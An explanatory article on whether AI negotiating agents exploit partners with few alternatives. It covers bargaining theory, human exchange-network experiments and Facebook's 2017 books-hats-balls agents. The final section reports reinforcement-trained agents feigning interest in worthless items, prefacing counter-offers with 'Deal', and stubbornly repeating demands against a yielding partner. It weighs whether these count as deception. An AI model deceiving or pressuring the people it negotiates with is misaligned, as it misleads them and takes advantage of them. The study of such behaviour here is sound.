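# Whether AI negotiators and Diplomacy agents learn to exploit partners with few alternatives

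## Alternatives, dependence and the games used to study them

What a negotiator can get depends heavily on what each side would do if the talks failed. A party with no other offer often has to accept a bad deal that it could refuse if it had a decent alternative. Researchers have built many AI systems that negotiate, including a 2017 Facebook program that divided up books, hats and balls, Meta's Diplomacy player Cicero, and the general-purpose language models of 2026. Some of these systems bargain hard and some of them lie. Whether they also take more from a partner *because* that partner has no better alternative is a separate question.

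Suppose the owner of a closing workshop wants to sell a lathe and has found only one buyer. If that buyer walks away, the lathe goes to a scrap dealer for $400. The buyer has found several other sellers, the cheapest of whom wants $950 for an equally good lathe that would cost another $50 to move. Each party's *alternative* is the best it can get without this deal, which is $400 for the seller and a lathe at a full cost of $1,000 for the buyer. These alternatives set each party's *reservation price*, the worst price it should accept, so the seller should refuse anything under $400 and the buyer anything over $1,000. The $600 difference is the *surplus*, which is what a deal is worth to both parties together beyond their alternatives.

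Negotiation teachers call the alternative a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term from the handbook *Getting to Yes*. Economists often call it an outside option. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, traces the idea further back, to the "threat" or "disagreement" points of game theory, and warns that early definitions could wrongly suggest that an alternative cannot itself be a negotiated deal. The buyer might haggle over the $950 lathe too, for example, and in Diplomacy the alternative to an alliance with one player is usually an alliance with another.

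*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives language models business-school negotiation exercises, expresses the same ideas in symbols. If a deal is worth *u* to a party and its BATNA is worth *b*, the party's surplus is *s* = *u* − *b*. The two surpluses add up to the pie, *P*, and a party's pie share is *s*/*P*. If talks fail, each party gets its *b*. A price of $900 for the lathe would give the seller a surplus of $500 from the $600 pie, a pie share of five sixths.

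*Dependence* is how much a party would lose if this partner refused to deal. At a proposed price of $900, a refusal would cost the seller $500 and the buyer only $100, so the buyer has less to lose by pushing for a lower price. The gap narrows as the price falls, until at $700 each side would lose $300.

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory of power on dependence. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or Pab = Dba. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A can provide, and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for what B would give up by going elsewhere. Someone building a home depends on a lender more if they badly want the house and less if other lenders will accept them. Power therefore belongs to a relation, and calling someone a powerful negotiator means little without saying over whom. In a line of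 three traders A–B–C, a minimal case from Bozzo and Franceschet (2018), *A theory on power in networks*, B can shut out either neighbour by dealing with the other, while A and C can deal only with B.

Power in this sense is also only a potential. It shows when A demands something that B would rather refuse, which A may never do. People can also hold and use this power without understanding it. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with, and who take turns. A third child then moves in and befriends only one of them. The child with two playmates now needs the original one less and, Emerson predicts, slowly comes to dominate their games, though none of the three may understand why. An AI agent could likewise exploit a partner's position without any concept of power, so researchers need to measure what it does.

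### Five behaviours

Reports about negotiating AI tend to run several kinds of conduct together. The lathe sale separates them:

- *Hard bargaining* is holding out for a large share without saying anything false. The buyer offers $450, and then offers $450 again.
- *Feigned interest* is claiming to want something worthless to oneself, so that giving it up looks like a concession. The buyer insists on having the lathe's broken lamp, then "gives up" the lamp for $50 off.
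- A *false alternative* is one that a party claims to have but does not. The buyer mentions a lathe across town for $600 that does not exist.
- *Exploiting limited alternatives* is taking a larger share because the partner has nothing better to turn to. The buyer hears that the scrap dealer is the only other taker and cuts its offer from $800 to $500.
- *Cultivating dependence* is acting to reduce a partner's alternatives or to raise its need for oneself. The buyer talks the seller into turning other callers away, and only then names a price.

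Lying about one's own alternatives is easy to confuse with exploiting a partner's lack of them, because both involve somebody's BATNA. But the lie can work even on a partner who has plenty of options. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Sellers*, describes a couple who bid $10,000 over the asking price for a house, about $20,000 more than they had planned, because of a rival bid that turned out to be invented. The lie could have worked even if they had other houses to choose from. The law-review article *Law of Bargaining* explains that such lies work because an offer from a third party implies a strong reservation price. It distinguishes them from bluffs about one's limit. An insurance adjuster who falsely calls $900 "all he could pay" does not commit fraud, while the law on invented outside offers is less settled.

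A party cultivates its partner's dependence before bargaining over price, sometimes long before. Emerson lists four changes that even out a lopsided relation: the weaker party comes to want the goods less or finds another source, or the stronger party comes to want more from the relation or loses its other sources. A party cultivating dependence reverses the first two, making its partner want the goods more and find less elsewhere.

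### Varying the partner's alternative

To test for exploitation, a researcher changes only the partner's alternative, keeping the goods, the values, the instructions and the partner the same, and checks whether the agent's demands and share change. In the lathe example, the researcher runs the sale once with a scrap dealer's $400 offer as the seller's alternative and once with a rival buyer's $800 offer. A buying agent that opens at $500 in the first sale and $820 in the second is using the seller's position. An agent that opens at $500 both times and never raises its offer is only bargaining hard, and it will lose the lathe to the rival buyer in the second sale.

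Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, ran this kind of test on people. Pairs divided a fixed sum of money, and both members knew what each would receive if they failed to agree. These no-deal payoffs varied almost continuously from pair to pair. Standard theory predicts that each extra dollar in the opponent's no-deal payoff reduces one's own result by 50 cents. People usually respond less than that. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found a response about half the predicted size. As a rough human benchmark, an agent whose result changes by 25 cents per dollar responds about as much as the people in that experiment. In the 2017 experiment, people came close to the full predicted response only when they could haggle freely and one side's no-deal payoff exceeded half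 the money, which made an even split worse for that side than no deal.

Small departures from the design can make the results hard to interpret. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave language models six versions of a house sale with stronger and weaker parties, but a party with a better alternative also had less time pressure, so either could account for a change in price. If the agent cannot learn the partner's alternative, its demands may stay the same out of ignorance rather than restraint. A partner with a good alternative will also often concede less, which changes the final price even if the agent behaves no differently. An opening demand, made before the partner has replied, is better evidence of the agent's own behavior, as are demands made to a partner that follows a script.

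The choice of which share to measure also matters. A buyer who always splits the surplus evenly pays $700 when the seller has only the scrap dealer and $900 when the seller has the $800 rival. The buyer's pie share is one half both times, but the seller receives $200 less without the rival. Comparing pie shares alone would miss this difference, so the comparison must also include the price or the share of the whole sum.

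A high score doesn't show that an agent exploits partners with few alternatives. The agent may repeat its demands until any partner gives in, it may have met a weak negotiator, or it may be good at spotting trades that benefit both sides. Lying isn't sufficient evidence either. An agent that invents a rival offer regardless of its partner's alternatives is deceptive, but it isn't responding to a lack of options. An agent can also exploit a partner with few alternatives without lying. Zhu and colleagues report lying separately from payoffs.

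### How an agent comes to negotiate

*Supervised training* starts from records of people negotiating. The system predicts, word by word, what a person wrote next, and a training program adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), the work behind the Facebook program, used this method on 5,808 conversations between paid online workers. An agent trained this way imitates people and pursues a good deal only as far as they did.

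*Reinforcement learning* trains the agent on a score instead of the record. The agent negotiates, the deal earns points, and the training program adjusts the weights so that choices leading to better-than-usual results become more likely. Nobody specifies the tactics, so training reinforces those that raise the score, whether or not the designers would have approved of them.

This kind of training needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the agent practises against copies or versions of itself, which may be learning too. A *fixed partner* does not learn while the agent does. Lewis and colleagues froze the partner at the imitation stage because the messages drifted away from human language when both sides kept learning. They call this self-play, and the partner did start out as the same model, but "fixed partner" is more exact. Shah and colleagues use "self-play" to mean one model playing both sides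 of a negotiation without any training.

The choice of opponent limits what an agent can learn. An agent trained against a fixed partner that concedes the third time it hears a demand can do well by repeating demands, and the partner will never learn to walk out. Similarly, if every training partner has the same alternative, the agent never earns a higher score by treating partners with poor alternatives differently from those with good ones.

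A *prompted language model* gets no bargaining practice from the experiment, and its weights don't change. Its developer has already trained it, mostly on large amounts of text. The researcher tells it in ordinary language that, for example, it is selling a house, its lowest price is $225,000, and what it will have if the sale falls through. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from the task itself. If a prompted model exploits a partner who has no alternatives, the tendency came from its earlier training or from the wording of the prompt, and the experiment alone can't show which.

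### Dividing books, hats and balls

In the game that Lewis and colleagues used, two players divide a pile of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) that both can see. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each of them. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. They exchange written messages until one of them marks the deal as done. Both then enter separately who gets what, and if the entries conflict, both score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

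Suppose two players are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. The first values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. The second values the book at 1, each ball at 3 and the hats at nothing. If the first takes the book and the hats and the second takes the balls, they score 10 and 9. Neither knows the other's values at the start, so the first player can pretend to want the balls and later give them up as if making a real concession.

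The game can't be used to test whether agents exploit partners with limited alternatives. Both players score zero whenever they fail to agree, so the partner's alternative never changes. A version in which one player kept, say, 4 points after a breakdown would allow the test.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Under Wizards of the Coast's rulebook, *The Rules of The Game of International Intrigue* (2008), each of up to seven players controls one great power: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Powers are assigned at random, and nothing else in the game depends on chance. The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. Russia starts with four and the other powers with three each. The first power to hold 18 wins, but the surviving players can also agree to share a draw.

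Before each turn the players talk, in private if they like, and may say anything. Then they write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Every unit has the same strength, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. But a unit can give up its own move to support another unit, even another power's, which adds one to that unit's strength and lets it dislodge a lone defender. A player who wants to expand therefore needs neighbours to lend support, or at least to stay out of the way, and no promise to do either is binding. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* warn that no player begins with the means to eliminate another alone, and that habitual liars eventually run out of allies. Researchers use two forms of the game: *full-press*, where players can freely send private messages, and *no-press*, where they can signal only through their moves. Even without talk, the game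 is hard to compute, because one player can have up to 34 units with around 26 possible orders each, by Xu and colleagues' count.

Dependence is common in Diplomacy, but it isn't recorded as a number. If Italy and Russia have both turned Austria away, Austria depends heavily on Turkey. Turkey would be exploiting that dependence if it asked for a supply centre in return for its support, and cultivating it if it had encouraged Austria to quarrel with Italy in the first place. A broken promise is weaker evidence of exploitation, since a player may betray an ally because a neighbouring province is undefended, regardless of the ally's other options. Telling these motives apart would ideally involve comparing play from the same board position with only Italy's willingness to help Austria changed. Ordinary games almost never allow this comparison, because all seven players move at once and everyone's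 alternatives shift each turn.

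## What bargaining theory predicts when one side has few alternatives

Dependence is hard to measure in an ordinary game of Diplomacy, but much easier when two parties divide a fixed sum and each knows what the other will get if they fail to agree. Economists have worked out how such parties should divide the sum, but two of their best-known answers differ on how much one side gains when the other's alternative gets worse.

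### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash published a model of bargaining between two fully rational parties with equal bargaining skill, each with a fixed payoff if there is no deal. The model predicts the *Nash bargaining solution*, which is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over those payoffs. Some Diplomacy agents use this solution to choose which agreements to propose.

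When the parties are dividing money, the rule comes down to an even split of the surplus, because two gains with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. If the total is *S*, the agent's alternative is *d*₁ and the partner's is *d*₂, the agent gets

*d*₁ + (*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

Suppose there are 10 points to divide, the agent has no alternative, and the partner has one worth 4. The surplus is 6, so the agent gets half of that, 3, and the partner gets 7. If the partner's alternative disappears, the surplus becomes 10 and the agent gets 5. If instead the partner keeps its alternative and the agent finds one also worth 4, the surplus is 2 and the agent again gets 5, which is 4 plus half the surplus.

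So an agent can gain as much by weakening its partner as by strengthening itself, which gives a self-interested agent a reason to make its partner dependent on it. It should be willing to spend up to 2 points on removing the partner's alternative, even though its gain comes entirely out of the partner's share. Sometimes the partner weakens its own position by sinking money into a project that is useful only with this agent (economists call this hold-up). Weakening the partner is riskier than finding another offer, though, because an agent that only removed its partner's offer has nothing if the talks fail, while one that found its own offer still has 4 points.

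Whether researchers can detect this gain depends on what they measure. If they record only what the agent could get on its own, they see no change, because that amount stays at 0 while the agent's share rises from 3 to 5. They can detect the gain if they record the most the agent could demand before the partner would rather leave. This measure takes the partner's response into account, and it rises from 6 to 10 when the partner loses an alternative worth 4.

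In 1953 Nash extended the theory to parties who choose their threats. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these threats set the no-deal payoffs. A party can gain from a threat that would hurt itself, as long as it would hurt the partner more. If the agent from the example threatens a lawsuit that would take 1 point from itself and 3 from the partner, the no-deal payoffs drop from 0 and 4 to −1 and 1, and the agent's share rises from 3 to 4 without anyone going to court. This works only if the agent is bound to sue when the talks fail. Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that bargainers can often bind themselves in this way.

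### The outside-option principle

The same doubt applies to the partner's threat to leave. If the partner can expect 5 points by staying, the agent has little reason to believe it will leave for 4.

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, two parties take turns proposing a split, and each refusal delays agreement. Suppose they are splitting 10 points, and a point received one round later is worth only 0.9 of a point now. A proposer must offer the other side at least what it could get by refusing and making the next proposal itself. If a proposer can expect *x* points, the responder can get the equivalent of 0.9*x* by waiting. So 10 − *x* = 0.9*x*, which makes *x* about 5.26. As the rounds get shorter, less value is lost by waiting, and the split approaches 5–5. But if one party discounts the future at three times its partner's rate, it gets only a quarter of the points when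 rounds are short. In this model, time pressure alone could shift the price in a test like Shah and colleagues' house sales.

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton extended the model so that a party that has just refused an offer may quit and take its alternative. With 10 points to divide, equal patience and short rounds, an alternative worth 4 changes nothing, because its holder does better by staying. If the alternative is worth 6, its holder must get 6 to stay, but gets no more than that, so the other party keeps 4. The *outside-option principle* is that an alternative affects the deal only if it is worth more than the share its holder would get without it.

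| Agent's alternative | Partner's alternative | Nash solution (agent–partner) | Outside-option principle (agent–partner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5–5 | 5–5 |
| 0 | 4 | 3–7 | 5–5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5–5 | 5–5 |
| 0 | 6 | 2–8 | 4–6 |

On this principle, an agent gains much less by making its partner dependent. Cutting the partner's alternative from 6 to 5 earns the agent 1 point, and cutting it further earns nothing more. The principle also means that an experimenter who varies the partner's alternative only between 0 and 4 might see no response from an AI agent that would respond strongly to a change from 4 to 8.

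Which theory applies depends on how the talks can end. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that alternating offers can also lead to the Nash solution, whether the parties settle because they are impatient or because they fear that the talks will break down. The no-deal payoff in the formula depends on which pressure is stronger. If the main pressure is the risk that an outside event ends the talks, the payoff is what each party would have after the breakdown. If the main pressure is delay, the payoff is what each party gets while the talks continue, such as the workers' and the employer's incomes during a strike. An offer that a party can accept at any time belongs in neither version and only sets a floor under that party's share. In the lathe sale, the scrap dealer's $400 goes into the formula if the landlord might lock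 the workshop any day and force the seller to scrap the machine. If the seller can call the scrap dealer at any time, the $400 is only a floor.

Experiments with people give the outside-option principle some support. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested their principle against the common practice of putting outside options straight into the Nash formula, and the principle predicted the results well by comparison. People in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments usually responded less than the Nash solution predicts, and their behavior doesn't fit either theory neatly.

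Small changes in the rules about who can walk out can matter a lot. In the model economists call a bazaar, only the party answering an offer can leave. In the one they call a high-tech market, the party that made the offer can also leave once the other refuses, which makes it easier to present an offer as final. Theory gives the first proposer much more power in the high-tech market. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared the two in the laboratory, and the results agreed with theory after allowing for a sizeable fraction of people who dislike unequal outcomes. The theory isn't settled, however. Binmore and colleagues call it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different model.

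Everything so far assumes that each side knows the other's alternative. If they don't, a weak party may gain by acting as a strong one would, and a strong party may have to sacrifice something, for example by holding out for longer, to prove that it isn't bluffing. Theory then allows very many outcomes, but it does suggest what a lie would be worth. In the Nash solution, an agent that has no alternative but convinces its partner that it has one worth 4 gains 2 points. Under the outside-option principle, the same lie gains nothing, and the agent would have to claim an alternative worth more than 5 to gain anything.

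### Exchange networks

A party's alternative is often a deal with someone else, who also has alternatives. Economists and sociologists study such cases as *exchange networks*, in which lines connect the traders who can deal with each other.

Suppose that in the same A–B–C line, each neighbouring pair can share $10 but B may close only one deal. If A and B agree on $5 each, C gets nothing, so C would offer B $6. A then has to offer more than $6 or lose the deal. The bidding can stop only when B gets nearly all of the $10. If B could close two deals, it would have no reason to turn either neighbour away, so A and C would not have to compete and B could split $10 evenly with each. B's power therefore comes from the limit on its deals as well as its position in the middle.

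*Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2018) extends the Nash solution to such networks. An outcome is *stable* if no two traders could both do better by switching to each other. It is *balanced* if, in addition, the two parties to every deal gain equally over their best alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a trader can share $2 with one neighbour or $1 with another. The second neighbour would otherwise get nothing, so the trader could get the whole $1 there. The first neighbour has no alternative, so the two split the remaining $1 of the $2 evenly, and the trader gets $1.50.

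Traders can reach such prices without seeing the whole network. Bayati and colleagues model traders who estimate their own and their neighbours' best alternatives, offer to split what is left, and revise their estimates as new offers come in. If a balanced outcome exists, the offers converge to one, and the time they take to get close hardly depends on the network's size. Some networks have no stable outcome. For example, if any two of three traders can share $10 but each can make only one deal, the trader left out can always offer one of the others a better deal.

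Longer lines show why counting a trader's partners isn't enough to judge its power. In the line A–B–C–D–E, traders B, C and D have two neighbours each, and C is the most central. But Bozzo and Franceschet point out that B and D should be the powerful ones. B can deal with A, who has nobody else, while C can deal only with B and D, who both have someone weaker to turn to. If each pair can share $10 and each trader may close one deal, the balanced outcome gives B and D $10 each and C nothing. If E is removed, C still has the same two neighbours, but D now depends on C as A depends on B, and the balanced outcome gives B and C about $6.67 each.

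The rules of contact can matter as much as the number of partners. The survey by Binmore and colleagues considers a seller who has one item and no use for it, and two buyers who value it at different amounts, say $12 and $10. If the seller announces prices to both buyers at once and both can make counter-offers, the item sells for about $10. If the seller must telephone one buyer at a time, and can switch buyers only when it is the seller's turn to make an offer, the price falls to about $6. The second buyer then has no effect on the price, because calling that buyer only restarts the haggling with someone who values the item less. If the first buyer values the item at $30 instead of $12, the price is about $15 under both sets of rules. The outside-option principle applies here because the second buyer's $10 is less than the seller would get anyway.

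### What people do in exchange networks

Sociologists have tested these ideas in laboratories since the 1970s. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews the experiments. In the standard design, which Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues introduced in 1983, each person gets a random position in a network and keeps it throughout. Connected pairs exchange offers on how to split a fixed amount until they agree or run out of time, and a pair that fails to agree gets nothing. Cook and colleagues hid each participant's profits from the others, so that a wish for equal outcomes would affect the bargaining less.

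An earlier experiment by Cook and Emerson (1978) comes closer to varying the quality of people's alternatives. Everyone had the same number of partners, but in some networks a deal with the central person was worth more than a deal between two of the others. The gap between the central person's earnings and everyone else's persisted in those networks, but shrank to almost nothing when all deals were worth the same.

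Weak parties can also combine. Cook and Gillmore (1984) let the two weaker members of a three-person network form a coalition against the stronger one. They often did, and the coalition then split the profits almost equally with the stronger member. Coalitions were more common where the power imbalance was larger. An agent that exploits isolated partners may therefore give them a reason to combine against it.

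*A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010) reports the largest of these tests, with 36 people in each network. They played 54 games of 60 seconds each, with $2 to split on every connection and limits on how many deals each person could close. Players saw the offers their neighbours made to them, how many partners those neighbours had and how many deals they could close, and the best offers available to them. They closed more than 85% of the possible deals. As theory predicts, people with more partners tended to get better terms, and people who could close more deals tended to get worse ones. Competition that players couldn't see also affected the splits. In one network, two groups had identical immediate surroundings but different neighbours two steps away, and the group with better-connected players two steps away did better.

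But people rarely used their advantage as fully as the theory allows. More than a third of the deals in those games were even splits, and very lopsided ones were rare, even though a player with two neighbours who can't deal with anyone else should in theory take nearly all the money. Most of the money that players failed to earn was lost because they couldn't agree on a split. David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared the predictions of ten theories of exchange networks in 2008, and Neuhofer and colleagues report that the theory behind the balanced outcome came ninth. The balanced outcome still helps predict who will have the advantage, but people tend to divide the money more evenly than it predicts.

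### When an agent should hold back

A self-interested agent may do better by holding back if it will meet the same partner again. Suppose it can take 5 points from every deal, or demand 8 now and lose the partner for good. If the chance of another deal after each one is more than 3 in 8, taking 5 earns more on average. But this calculation assumes the partner will be able to leave later. If the partner will never have an alternative, the agent can demand 8 every time. Reputation can protect such a partner if other people hear how the agent behaved and can still choose whom to deal with.

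Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, argue that people who deal with each other often, and on fairly equal terms, come to value the relationship itself. Their three experiments support this, including the prediction that people will stay with a partner despite attractive alternatives. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared binding agreements with an exchange of favours, in which nobody knows whether the other side will return one. It predicted that people would use their power less when exchanging favours, and its experiment supported the general argument but only some of the specific predictions.

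A partner can also protect itself by refusing offers it considers unfair, even when refusing leaves it worse off. If a partner with no alternative would turn down anything under 3 points out of 10, an agent making a single final offer can keep at most 7, just as if the partner had an alternative worth 3. A purely self-interested partner would accept even a tiny share, but responders in experiments rarely accept so little.

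Strengthening one's own alternative can also reduce goodwill. A publisher might, for example, keep its own printing presses on standby just to get better terms from a printing company. Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, tested this kind of move in an experiment where a buyer and a seller could share 100 units. The seller could first pay 10 for an alternative worth 25, 35 or 65, depending on the version of the experiment, and the buyer then made one final offer. If both cared only about money, the seller would always pay, and the buyer would offer just enough to match the alternative. In the experiment, the premium buyers offered above the seller's alternative shrank as the alternative grew. Sellers who passed up the alternative worth 65 got better offers than sellers who passed up a smaller one.

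Buyers might have been punishing sellers for seeking leverage, or they might have felt less generous towards someone who already had a good alternative. To separate these explanations, Morita and Servátka let sellers choose their alternative in one version and had a computer assign it at random in another. The premium shrank in both versions. Comparing the two, they concluded that buyers punished sellers for choosing the alternative only when it was worth 65.

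## Deal or No Deal: feigned interest and stubborn demands

The negotiating agents that Facebook's researchers built in 2017 lost many deals because people will sometimes refuse a poor offer even when refusing leaves them worse off. Lewis and colleagues measured these lost deals carefully. They also claimed that the agents had learned to deceive, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

### Learning to score points

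Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the people in their 5,808 recorded conversations. Given six numbers, the count of each of the three kinds of item and its value to the agent, the network learned to predict every word of the conversation, including the partner's. The agent wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. The people it imitated had reached a deal in 80% of conversations and averaged 6 points out of 10, and the training did not reward the agent for doing better than they had.

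Reinforcement learning supplied that push by having the agent negotiate with a frozen copy of the imitation model in 4,086 simulated conversations. After each one, the training program compared the agent's score with its running average. If the average was 6, a score of 10 made every word the agent had written more likely in similar situations, and a score of 2 made those words less likely. A word's weight in the update fell by 5% for each word further back, so a word written 30 words before the end counted about a fifth as much as the last one. After every four of these updates, the program made one imitation update to keep the agent's messages close to human English.

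Lewis and colleagues also gave some agents a way to plan ahead, called *rollouts*. Before sending a message, the agent drafts 10 candidates. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation 5 times, writing both sides' messages itself, and it sends the candidate with the highest average score. Rollouts don't change the network's weights, so an agent can use them with or without reinforcement learning.

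Both methods can favour messages that the imitation model rates as unlikely. Suppose the partner has offered a split worth 6 points. People usually accept such offers, so the imitation model rates "deal" as a likely reply and a demand for more as an unlikely one. But if the simulated partner gives in to the demand in four of five conversations, for 9 points each time, and the fifth ends without a deal, the demand averages 7.2 points and the agent sends it. Lewis and colleagues point out that a deceptive message may also score highly, even though the imitation model rates it as unlikely because the people in their data were generally honest.

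However, rollouts can only pick from the messages that the agent drafts. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, noted that these drafts are often paraphrases of one another, in which case it hardly matters which one the agent sends. Their agent first chose one of 50 learned codes, each representing a message's possible effect on the conversation, and then put the message into words. Reinforcement learning changed how the agent chose codes but not how it worded messages, so its decisions could improve without its English getting worse.

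### The worthless books

The main example of deception in the 2017 paper is a negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball. The agent, which used reinforcement learning and rollouts, valued each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. Its human partner valued each book at 1, and each hat and the ball at 2.

The agent opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books it had no use for. The human refused and said the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent then said it needed the hats and the human could have the rest. The human agreed, and they scored 10 and 6.

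On the deceptive reading, the agent feigned interest in the books so that giving them up would look like a concession. The human saw the offer improve from 2 points to 6 and may have felt they had won something. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this pattern. They describe deceit as a complex skill that requires hypothesising what the other side believes, and say their agents learned it simply by trying to achieve their goals.

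A simpler explanation fits the conversation equally well. Asking for most of the pile is an ordinary way to start haggling, and an agent trained on human conversations can pick it up by imitation. When the imitation model negotiated with itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data. After the human refused, any new proposal that kept both hats was worth 10 points to the agent, with or without the books, so it made sense to pick one the human was likely to accept. An agent could do all this without representing what the human believed about the books. Rollouts give the deceptive reading some support because they involve predicting the partner's replies, but a system can do that without modeling the partner's beliefs.

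It also isn't clear that asking for the books helped. In another of the paper's examples, the agent asked for a book and a hat in its first message and offered the three balls, which were worth nothing to it. The human asked for the book instead, the agent repeated its demand, and they ended with the same scores as before, 10 and 6. The agent bargained hard without feigning interest in anything. In the negotiation over the worthless books, the only literally false statement was the human's, since the ball was worth points to them.

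The agent may have misled people more directly by sounding agreeable. It often began a message with words like "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this from the data, where messages that begin with agreement tend to come at the end of a conversation and are rarely followed by more haggling. If so, the agent used these words because of how people respond to them, regardless of whether it had agreed.

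Whether any of this counts as deception depends partly on the definition. Some philosophers require an intention to deceive, but others don't. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, which discusses the Facebook agents, describes an account of the second kind by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a signal is deceptive if it systematically pushes the receiver's beliefs away from the truth and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. A firefly that imitates another species' mating signal to catch prey can deceive in this sense, even if it has no intention to deceive.

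By Skyrms's standard, the agents deceived people if they regularly asked for worthless items, if this led their partners to overestimate how much they wanted those items, and if they gained from the mistake. Researchers could measure all three, but the 2017 paper measures none. It reports "numerous cases" but gives no rate for these agents, the imitation agent or people, so readers can't tell whether training made the behaviour more common. A better test would check whether the agent asked for worthless items more often when its partner wanted them, because giving up an item that nobody else wants gains nothing. The paper's examples all come from the agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts, so they can't show which of the two produced the behaviour, or whether imitation alone would have.

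The article is about when such behaviour is wrong. It argues that a negotiator who misstates their limit breaks no trust if both sides expect such statements to be false, as car buyers and dealers in the United States usually do. Feigned interest might be acceptable for the same reason. But people may not expect a chatbot to haggle like a car dealer, which the article leaves for surveys to determine.

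### Why the toughest agent gained nothing against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents, first against the imitation model and then against people recruited online. Each pair of scores in the table below starts with the agent's average, and failed negotiations count as 0.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
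| Imitation only | 5.4–5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7–5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1–4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3–5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3–5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2–5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3–4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6–4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitation model, the agent with both methods scored about twice as much as its partner and almost always got a deal. It also outscored people, averaging 4.6 points to their 4.2. The agent that only imitated people earned about as much, 4.7 points, but its human partners averaged 5.8. The agent with rollouts alone earned the most against people.

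The combined agent averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent, but it reached too few deals. It would have needed one in about 59% of conversations to match the imitation agent's overall score. Its conversations with people were also longer, averaging 7.2 turns compared with 5.3. The agents trained or planning for points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people, many of whom preferred 0 points to giving in.

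Most of what the human partners lost came from these failed negotiations. When they reached a deal with the combined agent, they averaged 7.1 points, only half a point less than with the imitation agent. The combined agent gained 1.8 points per deal, so most of its gain must have come from better trades, in which each side got more of what it valued. About 82% of its deals left no way to improve one side's score without lowering the other's, compared with 66% for the imitation agent. These figures probably make the agent look somewhat better than it was, because the people with the worst offers were presumably the most likely to walk away.

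Refusing a deal may also have cost people little or no money, even though they lost points. When Lewis and colleagues collected their data, they paid workers 15 cents per conversation plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. If the same terms applied in the tests, someone who turned down a deal worth 4 points lost no money. The researchers also told people in the tests that they were negotiating with another person, which may have affected how they reacted to the repeated demands.

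### Training against a partner that gives in

The agents' stubbornness might have been a side effect of training word by word, which ties an agent's strategy to its language, but an agent that kept the two apart was just as stubborn. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested an agent that first chose a move, such as proposing a particular split, and then found a suitable message among those that people had written. This made its messages more natural. After imitation training alone, it averaged 5.2 points against people and reached a deal 67% of the time. After reinforcement learning for its own points, it averaged 3.3 and reached a deal 38% of the time. A word-by-word agent's average fell from 4.7 points to 2.9.

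He and colleagues blamed the simulated partner, which often gave in after the agent had insisted for a few turns, whereas people got annoyed. Their training included a penalty for failing to reach a deal, but the agent can't have learned much from it if its partner rarely let a negotiation fail. The same thing happened in a second task, where the agents haggled over used goods from Craigslist. The agent trained for its own gain got its full target price whenever it made a deal, but it made one in only 22% of negotiations.

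Another of their agents combined imitation with a few hand-written rules. In the books-and-hats game, it estimated how much its partner valued each item. When the two sides disagreed, it gave up the item that was worth least to itself compared with its partner, and took something its partner didn't seem to want. It tied with people at 5.2 points each and reached a deal 72% of the time. An agent that gives up an item it has no use for can therefore be trading honestly. It is feigning interest only if it first leads its partner to think it wants the item.

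*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how agreeable the simulated partner could be. The partner valued the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. The trained agent asked for the balls and the hat, was offered the balls and one book, and repeated its request. The partner then accepted two books and scored 0, the same as if it had walked away. Chawla and colleagues trace this to the human data, in which about 80% of conversations end in a deal, so a model that imitates them learns to agree to almost anything. When two copies of the trained agent negotiated with each other, both kept repeating their demands.

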